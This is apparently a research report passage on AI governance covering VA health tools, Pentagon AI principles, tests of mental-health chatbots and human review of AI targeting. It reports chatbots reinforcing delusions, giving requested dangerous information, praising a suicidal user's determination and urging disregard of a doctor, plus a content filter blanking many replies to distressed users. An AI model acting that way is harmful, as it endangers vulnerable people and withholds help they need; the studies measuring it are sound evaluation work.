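A comparison within the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs health care for former soldiers, shows what a requirement can add to a general warning. VA warned in a 2023 bulletin that generative AI of any kind could harm veterans' privacy and safety. Its clinicians use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, to draft notes and summarise patients' care. VA has also been piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool built for clinical notes.

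Federal rules issued in April 2025 require agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI and manage their risks. VA gave the scribe that label, so it had to test the scribe before deployment and provide human oversight. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA had not given the chat tools the same label. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for them. But of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal application, 79 were clinical.

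The warning covered all three tools, but VA had to test only the one with the label. VA might have tested the scribe anyway, since it was designed for clinical work, so the comparison does not prove that the label led to the testing. It does show that an agency, like the maker of a "wellness" chatbot, can avoid a requirement by how it classifies a product.

Outside scrutiny then changed VA's practice. In January 2026 the inspectors warned of a risk to patients before finishing their review. VA responded by improving communication between its AI teams and its patient-safety centre. It also began working with the military's health agency so that staff could report AI-related incidents through an existing system. According to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), VA also accepted the recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact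 and require safeguards.

VA changed its suicide-prevention software, REACH VET, after public criticism. The decision-support system flags about 6,700 veterans a month for extra help. An investigation published by The Markup (2024) found that it favoured white men and ignored military sexual trauma, which is linked to suicide risk. VA officials had considered including military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but left it out. One in three women and one in 50 men have told a VA clinician that they experienced such trauma.

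The veterans' group Disabled American Veterans recommended a revision in March 2024 (Government Executive, 2024), and the investigation followed in May. In September a senator introduced a bill that would have required VA to add sexual trauma and violence by partners as factors within 60 days of enactment (The Markup, 2024). By July 2025, VA was moving to a second version that included both (Government Executive, 2025). VA may have planned some of this already, but the order of events suggests that the pressure helped. It also helped that the critics could find out which variables the program used, which people harmed by military software can rarely do.

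Audits have prompted paperwork at the Pentagon too. The AI office increased its work on the overdue policies after the inspector general began asking about them, and produced the missing implementation plan in time to have that recommendation closed. GAO reports that, in response to another review, the department created an annual process for deciding whether its AI strategy needs updating. Auditors can verify that a plan or process exists much more easily than they can verify that a targeting system has become safer, so agencies may learn to respond to criticism by producing documents.

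In industry, the pressure to act on responsible AI principles often comes from regulators and customers. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners cited the risk of breaking a law to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work. Other practitioners found that explainability gained support once clients asked for it. This supports the case for writing such demands into defence contracts.

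Agencies may not do useful work, even when it takes little effort, unless they are required to. In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that officials at the Defense Department, VA and two other agencies were not prepared to share lessons from their purchases, because their policies did not require them to collect any. But requirements alone are not enough, since an earlier GAO review found that federal agencies had not met all the existing AI requirements in law and official guidance.

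### Three explanations for the gap

The first possible explanation is that the principles had no effect on what staff did. The experiment on codes suggests this, as do the four Pentagon projects without matching requirements. The principles did change the department's organisation, since it created posts, a council and a toolkit to apply them. It is much less certain whether they affected its weapons and software, because GAO's published results mostly concern guidance, plans and meetings.

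A second explanation is that principles work only when an organisation has people with the time and authority to apply them. The empty posts, the problems during the council's gap and the complaints from industry all support this. Officials also tend to offer this explanation, but that is weak evidence because almost any office will say that it needs more staff.

The third explanation is that new policy overrode the principles. The January 2026 strategy directed staff to treat delay as the greater danger. In health care, FedScoop links VA's weak safeguards to the administration's push to reduce oversight, but the same federal rules required agencies both to remove barriers and to control high-impact uses.

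New policy can explain only part of the Pentagon's failures, because some began before it. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before the present administration took office, and the directive defining the AI office's powers had been overdue since 2022. The survey closed almost five months before Hegseth signed the strategy, although a shift in priorities during 2025 could have influenced some answers. The strategy may help to explain why posts remained unfilled and lines of effort unfinished in 2026. On present evidence, a shortage of staff and authority best explains the earlier failures, and new policy may since have made them harder to repair.

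A better test would follow the same projects over time. Suppose auditors had inspected 40 deployed systems in mid-2025, half of them with a full-time Responsible AI specialist, and returned in 2027. Each time, they would count the systems whose outputs somebody was actually monitoring. With invented numbers, each explanation taken alone predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | 20 systems with a specialist, 2025 to 2027 | 20 systems without one, 2025 to 2027 |
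|---|---|---|
| Principles had no effect | 8 to 8 | 8 to 8 |
| Principles need staff and authority | 16 to 16 | 6 to 6 |
| New policy overrode them | 14 to 6 | 14 to 6 |

If the figure fell from 16 to 7 among systems with a specialist but changed little among the others, that would suggest that staff had made a difference until the policy changed.

This design has two weaknesses. First, every Pentagon project has been subject to the principles since 2020, so the design can't show whether a specialist would have achieved as much without them. To find out, auditors would need records from before 2020, which a project as old as Maven might have, or data from a similar armed force that has specialists but no principles. Second, careful project managers may be more likely to ask for a specialist, in which case their systems would look better whatever the specialist did. If the department fills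 its seven vacant posts, it could avoid this second problem by assigning the new staff to projects in random order.

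## Whether mental-health chatbots behave as promised

Mental-health chatbots are easier to check than the Pentagon's AI projects because a researcher can open one, describe a crisis and compare the reply with what its maker promised or a professional code requires. Researchers have published more than a dozen such tests since 2024, and the results depend heavily on the age of the models.

Promises about mental-health support vary between chatbots. On Character.AI, which hosts chatbot personas, one called Therapist claimed to be a licensed counsellor, while the site told users in small print to treat everything the persona said as fiction. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist, but says it trains the model to recognise distress and guide people towards help. Anthropic says its classifiers recognise signs of crisis and offer support in real time, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are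 getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires more of human therapists, who must work within their competence or refer the client elsewhere, and must base their judgements on scientific knowledge.

### Prompted therapists and professional codes

Many mental-health chatbots are general models given instructions, called prompts, to act as a therapist. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, examined whether prompts can make a model follow professional codes. Over 18 months to October 2024, seven peer counsellors from an online support service wrote prompts based on cognitive behavioural therapy and tested them in 110 sessions, acting as the clients themselves. The Brown University team used published transcripts to simulate 27 more sessions, and three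 licensed psychologists reviewed the model's replies.

The team identified 15 ethical risks in five groups: ignoring the client's circumstances, collaborating poorly, feigning empathy, discriminating unfairly and mishandling crises. In several sessions, for example, the chatbot labelled completely different thoughts "black-and-white thinking", a stock term from self-help books.

This study describes failures but doesn't report how often a typical user would meet each one. Developers have since replaced all the models it used, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, found failures by both chatbots and humans. The chatbots abruptly ended sessions when users mentioned self-harm, while human peer counsellors carried on without the training to handle a crisis. In Brown University's *New study: AI chatbots systematically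 violate mental health ethics standards* (2025), Iftikhar accepts that human therapists run the same risks, though they answer to boards and courts.

### Tests of suicide risk and unsafe replies in 2025

*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, August 2025) is the most widely cited test. The researchers sent 29 chatbots a fixed series of messages, based on a standard clinical scale, that signalled rising suicide risk. Twenty-four of the chatbots were mental-health products and five were general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

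None of the 29 chatbots gave an adequate response. The researchers rated 15 marginal, meaning the help fell short but probably didn't increase the risk, and 14 inadequate. One chatbot praised the user's determination. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave a phone number for another country.

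Giving a wrong phone number is a serious fault, but a developer can fix it without making the model better at recognising danger. The result "none adequate" therefore combines very different kinds of failure. It still counts against products sold for mental health, because a working local number is close to the minimum a crisis protocol should provide.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, a Stanford-led team (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with 16 human therapists. A psychiatrist helped write ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Every model they tested, including GPT-4o, responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for the therapists. Five commercial therapy bots did so about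 50% of the time. Some models expressed sympathy for a user who had hinted at suicide, then gave the dangerous information the user had requested.

The researchers gave the general models a prompt summarising clinical guidelines, which greatly improved their replies. The scores for individual therapy bots are much less certain, because each bot received only ten messages and a single reply could change its score by ten percentage points.

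### A crisis notice in 4 of 14 cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex. A banner linking to the American crisis line appeared for only 4 of the descriptions and in none of the 160 replies to the other ten.

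The banner appeared in an odd pattern. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the message also included normal test results. Considering a method of suicide generally makes a case more urgent, yet the banner appeared less reliably for patients who had done so than for a patient who had no method in mind. Only one of the six descriptions that mentioned a method the patient had considered triggered it.

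Patients could still get help when the banner was missing. In the case with the test results, every reply included advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians had judged acceptable. But a company usually offers a banner as a safeguard for when the model's reply is inadequate, and this one is not dependable because normal blood test results can stop it from appearing.

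### Models released in 2026

The 2025 scores describe current models poorly. The broadest evidence comes from an August 2026 mental-health evaluation by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. The evaluation tested 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026, using more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who had symptoms of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

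Transluce found that GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of these conversations. The newest models did so in about 2–36%, depending on the model. Transluce also found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and were more likely to connect users with human support.

The remaining failures often began with a practical request. A model might help with a farewell note, or with creative writing even when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. Axios reports that models increasingly combine such help with advice to seek support in the same reply. This is better than giving the help alone, but a test that only looks for a hotline number would pass some dangerous replies.

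OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access to their systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed, so readers can judge how independent it was. It could test the older models only through the developers' programming interface, and the consumer apps may have behaved differently.

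*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) set a higher standard in October. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a checklist of what a good reply to each should contain. Three AI judges scored 25 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5.1, on about 6,900 checklist items, which the clinicians had weighted by importance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best, meeting 88.4% of the weighted items. The median was 71.4%, and reference answers written or edited by clinicians scored 98.7%.

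| What the checklist asked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Current models are thus good at avoiding harm but weaker at actively helping. Even when a model had fully recognised a crisis, it missed at least one item of practical help 35.3% of the time. In a sample of 200 such cases, however, most of the failures involved incomplete or generic guidance, and 94.5% of the responses still offered some route to human help. If the sample is typical, models offered no such route in about 2% of the conversations in which they had fully recognised the crisis.

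The low score for disclaimers needs similar caution, because the software that drafted the checklists put a disclaimer item in nearly every one, and clinicians gave these items little weight. The score matters more for transparency. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* criticised chatbots in November 2025 for not clearly telling teenagers their limits, such as being unable to recognise every warning sign.

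Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models a reply that met an item they had missed. For 85% of the lost marks, by weight, a model could identify the complying reply once it was shown the item, but did not rate it as the better message to send. The models often generated arguments for leaving out the practical help. Clinicians would have to decide whether those arguments are correct, but the result suggests that developers could improve many replies by changing the standard they train for, without waiting for more capable models.

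A newer version of a model is not always better. Claude Fable 5.1 outscored Fable 5 overall because Fable 5 returned more blank replies, apparently because of a content filter. In conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 did slightly better, scoring 74.9% to Fable 5.1's 72.6%. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which a user grew more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model.

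### Trials and the makers' own figures

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can help comes from the Therabot trial, which Heinz and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or to join a waiting list (104 people). Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety scores, measured on a different scale, fell by 2.3 points with Therabot and 0.1 on the waiting list.

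These differences are substantial, but the trial tested the software together with clinical supervision. Moore and colleagues point out that clinicians checked every message and that the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. The trial also used a waiting list for comparison, the kind of weak control that the FDA's advisers wanted trials to avoid. Its results support supervised use of Therabot for the people admitted, who were not the people in the crisis tests.

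A newer study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), did include people at risk. It followed users of Sona, a wellness chatbot whose clinicians telephone anyone who reports suicidal thoughts. In April 2026, 81 of 624 participants reported such thoughts on a questionnaire. Clinicians began trying to reach them after 11 minutes on average, but got through to only 25 (31%). In July, the team added text messages and software that checked each conversation after it ended. After these changes, 172 of 650 participants triggered alerts, and clinicians reached 73 (42%).

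The prompt calls show that a company can have clinicians follow up on a chatbot's alerts, at least on weekdays, when Sona's clinicians were on duty. But more than half of the people who triggered an alert never spoke to a clinician. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls helped those who answered, and its authors work for the company that ran it.

In its own tests, reported in October 2025, OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. These results point in the same direction as Transluce's findings, but OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as a desirable answer.

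October Health reports that its companion, Luna, passed all 100 invented cases in a test. Luna and the test's main judge both ran on versions of GPT-5.6, so they may have overlooked the same problems. The company acknowledges that the test left out the emergency screen and the notifications, the parts a user in crisis would most need to work.

Some results are more favourable to chatbots. McBain and colleagues (2025) gave three models a standard test of how well people judge replies to suicidal statements. Two did as well as mental-health professionals or better, while Gemini scored at the level of untrained school staff. But a model that judges other people's replies well may still write poor ones. In a RAND survey cited by MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), 92.7% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. This is good evidence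 that chatbots meet a need, but users might also find a chatbot helpful when it endorses their delusions.

### Fairness between groups

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment comes from comparing diagnoses. In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues gave five models descriptions of fictional people and asked questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 75% of the time. Four of the models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and none showed stigma towards people with everyday troubles.

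Answers to survey questions may not predict how a model treats a user, but the team's test of models' replies also found large differences between symptoms. Models almost always responded well to mania, while GPT-4o responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. A product could therefore be fairly safe for one user and dangerous for another with a different illness, even though both were promised the same thing. Models later reinforced delusions less often, which should have narrowed this gap, but nobody appears to have repeated the stigma experiment on models from 2026.

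There is less evidence on other groups. In DistressBench, models scored 70.7% with users under 18 and 71.0% with adults, but the checklists did not require different kinds of help for minors. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) found a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 replies from ChatGPT, 8 from Gemini and 4 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Those numbers are low, but they don't show that older people fare worse, because the study had no younger patients for comparison.

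Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on all kinds of illness and found no significant effect of race on how urgently it told patients to seek care. It underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. But the data are consistent with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients, so the test could have missed a serious bias.

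### How far to trust the tests

Most tests are much shorter than the conversations that worry clinicians. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, finds that most researchers send one scripted message and score one reply. Nearly all the longer conversations in DistressBench have three user messages, and Transluce's conversations average about 20 messages in total. DistressBench scores were lower in longer conversations (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%), though the longer cases may have been harder.

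Tests of longer use are less reassuring. In Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), companion chatbots at first discouraged a test user from abruptly stopping prescribed medication. Two later gave the user plans for tapering off antidepressants under their supervision and supported doing so, and one of them encouraged the user to disregard a doctor. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six leading models studied by the company Mpathic mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or developed slowly.

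*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models with real conversation histories from 18 people instead of invented users. Longer histories produced substantially more harmful replies, and newer models were not consistently better, which conflicts with Transluce's finding of broad improvement. One possible reason is that a real history already contains many replies in which an earlier chatbot agreed with the delusion, and the new model continues in the same way. Eighteen people are too few to represent all users, but their conversations are closer than simulated ones to the cases that end in court. However, IBTimes UK describes a test in which GPT-5.2 resisted a user's delusions even as the conversations grew longer.

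Expert disagreement limits how reliable any score can be. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. DistressBench's clinicians reached 0.64 when they checked a final reply against specific items. When they rated the safety of each message in a conversation, kappa was about 0.03, and the researchers abandoned that analysis. OpenAI's clinicians had also disagreed about a sizeable minority of replies. Experts can apply a specific checklist fairly consistently, but "safe" is evidently too vague for them to rate single messages consistently.

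Checklists are biased toward longer replies, which have more chances to meet an item. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote the longest replies in DistressBench. Their median length was 747 words, which someone in acute distress may not read. Adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh.

None of these studies measures how much harm a chatbot prevented or caused. Morrin and colleagues (2026) want researchers to record what happens to people after a conversation, including how they sleep and behave and how firmly they hold false beliefs, and to link donated transcripts to health records. Deaths would be very hard to study in a trial. Suppose one in 1,000 high-risk users would die by suicide within a year, and a better chatbot prevented a fifth of those deaths. A trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

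### What prompted the improvements

The dates help to separate the possible causes of the improvement, though they can't settle the question.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | WHO publishes its principles for AI in health |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | The Stanford-led team reports stigma and unsafe replies |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI over his suicide |
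| October 2025 | California adopts SB 243; OpenAI reports better results for an updated GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI; New York's companion law takes effect |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health |
| August 2026 | Transluce reports large improvements across several developers |

Principles alone explain little of the improvement, because the WHO published its principles three years before the release of GPT-4o, a model that often reinforced delusions. The principles may have helped to define a good reply once companies began to work on the problem. Lawsuits fit the timing better. OpenAI published a plan for helping people in crisis on the day the Raines sued the company, and reported its improved model two months later. Press coverage came with the lawsuits, so the dates can't separate the effects of the two.

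Some of the work began before the Raine suit, however. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5, released 19 days before the suit, gave fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. Complaints about flattering chatbots, earlier suits against other companies and ordinary technical progress could all have contributed to the improvement.

Law is a weaker explanation for the largest measured change, the improvement in how models respond to delusions. The New York and California duties mainly concern disclosure and suicide protocols, and they took effect after OpenAI's October update, although the company could anticipate them. In a study published less than two months after California's SB 243 took effect, ChatGPT Health did not reliably show its crisis notice, though it is unclear whether that law covers the product.

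Transluce's data could support a better test of whether lawsuits were the main cause of the improvement, because they include models from many developers over more than two years. If so, OpenAI's models should have improved faster after August 2025 than those of developers that had not been sued. Similar progress across developers would point to a shared cause, such as better training methods or fear of similar lawsuits.

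## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Nearly every set of AI principles relies on a person to notice when a chatbot misreads a crisis or a targeting program mislabels a vehicle, and for good reason. A reviewer may know something that isn't in the data, such as that a road is full of families because of a public holiday. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and there is no agreed formula for doing so. Unlike software, an officer who approves an unlawful strike can also be punished by a court.

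How many errors a reviewer catches depends on whether they judge each target independently of the software. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who judges independently and misses one in ten of those errors would let two through, but an officer who approves targets because the software proposed them might miss 18.

### Green's case against oversight policies

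In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve".

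Giving reviewers discretion demands more of them, and Green finds that people usually exercise it badly. Police in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake with software that estimates a defendant's risk, often overriding its recommendations to release people. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of these systems might have helped the police but made the judges' decisions worse.

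The texts that ask for "meaningful" input don't define the term, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh other information. Green points out that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already overrule the software, and that this power has rarely improved the results.

Green also argues that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, then blame that employee when something goes wrong. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended its child-welfare risk score partly on the grounds that staff could use their own judgement. That defence had some basis, because an evaluation found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors, which is the best counterexample in Green's review.

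Green would keep human reviewers, but he wants agencies to show that the proposed form of review works before they adopt a system, and then to get public approval. Most of his evidence comes from courts, police and welfare offices, so it can't establish how well military officers check targets. It still justifies putting the burden of proof on the agency. A defence ministry couldn't hold a public vote on a secret program, but it could give the evidence to a legislative committee.

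### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human, how well tested they said it was, and whether its advice was right.

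Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A short course on AI might make officers rely on AI more, although the researchers only measured people's knowledge and did not vary it experimentally.

Switching to match the AI's advice wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants also had little accuracy to lose by following it, because they identified only 53% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, where guessing would have scored about 50%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how much harm that reliance causes.

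A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

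Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made little difference to the civilians. This is encouraging, because officers should trust a tested system more than an untested one.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. But judging by the number of trials, this figure probably includes people who had already answered correctly, so it is poor evidence that cadets distrust AI.

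The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the study can't prove it because West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the academy surveyed them three years after the civilians. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a danger because the software raised no alarm. Identifying a still picture in a classroom exercise is also very different from approving strikes at four in the morning.

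An older review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. As targeting software improves, its remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for reviewers to catch. An officer whose program is wrong once in 1,000 proposals could go for days without seeing an error, and would have little reason to expect one.

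Fatal accidents have involved both errors by automated systems and people overruling a system that was right. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing 290 people.

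### The arithmetic of tempo

Reviewers faced far more pressure in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 than in any experiment. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

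A day has 86,400 seconds. If ten teams (an assumed number) shared the work equally and never paused:

- 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = one target every 86 seconds
- 10 teams × 86.4 seconds = 864 seconds, or 14.4 minutes per target

The software's supporters may have roughly ten teams in mind. Before the war, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Twenty people working in pairs make ten teams, but if they worked 12-hour shifts, only five teams would be on duty at a time, with 7.2 minutes for each target. Over the whole 38 days the pace was slower, at about one target every four minutes, which would give each of ten teams 42 minutes per target.

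This calculation probably understates the time officers had for the first day's targets, because planners are likely to have chosen many of them long before the war. Old files can be out of date, however, because a building's use can change after an analyst has approved it as a target. Targets found during the fighting are more up to date but get less scrutiny. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). In March, Noah Sylvia, a specialist quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), had already warned that the faster tempo was putting commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

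Fourteen minutes may be plenty for a reviewer to confirm that a target is a missile launcher, but not to find out who now uses a building. Some decisions must be made much faster. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes a hypothetical officer with 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a legal adviser with 30 seconds to comment. It proposes five questions for the adviser to work through, which leaves six seconds for each. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

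### Lavender

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is the best-known case of alleged rubber-stamping. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had relied heavily on Lavender's lists of suspected militants. According to his report, the lists held as many as 37,000 people, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, and about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

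The army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems are meant to aid human analysts, not replace them, and that the reported figures were "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, also think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

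If they are right, longer reviews might not have prevented many errors. Suppose commanders accept any identification with a 90% chance of being correct. If a reviewer checks only whether each name meets that standard, about one in ten approved names will be wrong, however long the check takes.

The Cove argues that an army needs a written procedure for such reviews whichever figures are correct. That is reasonable, but the figures still matter for judging what happened. A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly identified, while a 1% rate on a list of 3,700 would mean 37 were. Outsiders have no public record that shows which is closer to the truth.

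### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from 157, by a UN mission, to about 175, by Iranian media. American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

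Shafirko (2026), writing in Russian for the state outlet Vesti, summarized a Bloomberg report about the cause. According to Bloomberg, an American intelligence analyst noticed several years before the war that the site, which the United States had listed as military, had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, so the warning never reached commanders.

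The role of AI is less clear. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven, which Palantir supplies. IBTimes UK's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), overstates this finding, since AI was one of three reported causes. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

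Some commentators have gone beyond the evidence in one direction or the other. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, call it "increasingly certain" that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article by Kevin Baker, but Common Dreams summarises Baker as blaming people, including those who failed to update the database. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* warned that AI gets blamed even without evidence that anyone used it. That warning was fair early in the war, but the later report that Maven recommended the site weakens it in this case.

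David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, since American procedures call for one, but a human decision would not have helped if the reviewer could check only the official database. Both the recommendation and the check would have relied on the same outdated record. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check other sources, such as recent images of the site.

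Minab also tests the claim that human review gives the public someone to hold responsible. Nine months after the strike, the Pentagon has published no finding on who approved it or what that person saw.

### Clinicians who review chatbot alerts

Unlike a targeting officer, a clinician who reviews a chatbot's crisis alerts can call the person concerned and get information the software never had. This is a large advantage, but Sona's clinicians reached fewer than half of the users who triggered an alert.

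Reviewers can also be tempted to trust a system too little. An officer who approves everything a good targeting program proposes will usually be right, because most of its proposals are correct. Most crisis alerts, however, are false. In the earlier example of a million users, a clinician who dismissed every alert at the middle threshold would be right 88% of the time but would miss every person in danger whom the system had flagged. Training that warns only against trusting the system too much could make clinicians more likely to dismiss real alerts.

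A reviewer who sees only flagged conversations also can't help a user the detector missed, just as an officer who sees only proposed targets won't notice a launcher the program missed. Staff in the Therabot trial avoided this problem by reading every message.

Software influences even experts' judgements. Green cites an experiment by Kiani and colleagues (2020) in which an algorithm's errors made pathologists worse at classifying tumours. Their answers could be compared with a correct diagnosis, but clinicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe, so it is harder to tell when the software has misled them.

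### When review adds something

These cases and experiments suggest four conditions for useful review.

| Condition | Officer approving targets | Clinician reviewing alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to examine the evidence, not only the label | Enough staff for the number of alerts |
| Independent information | Recent images or a source the software did not use | A conversation with the user |
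| Power to refuse | No penalty for delaying a doubtful strike | Authority to interrupt the chatbot and arrange care |
| Feedback on errors | An assessment of whom the strike harmed | A record of what happened to the user |

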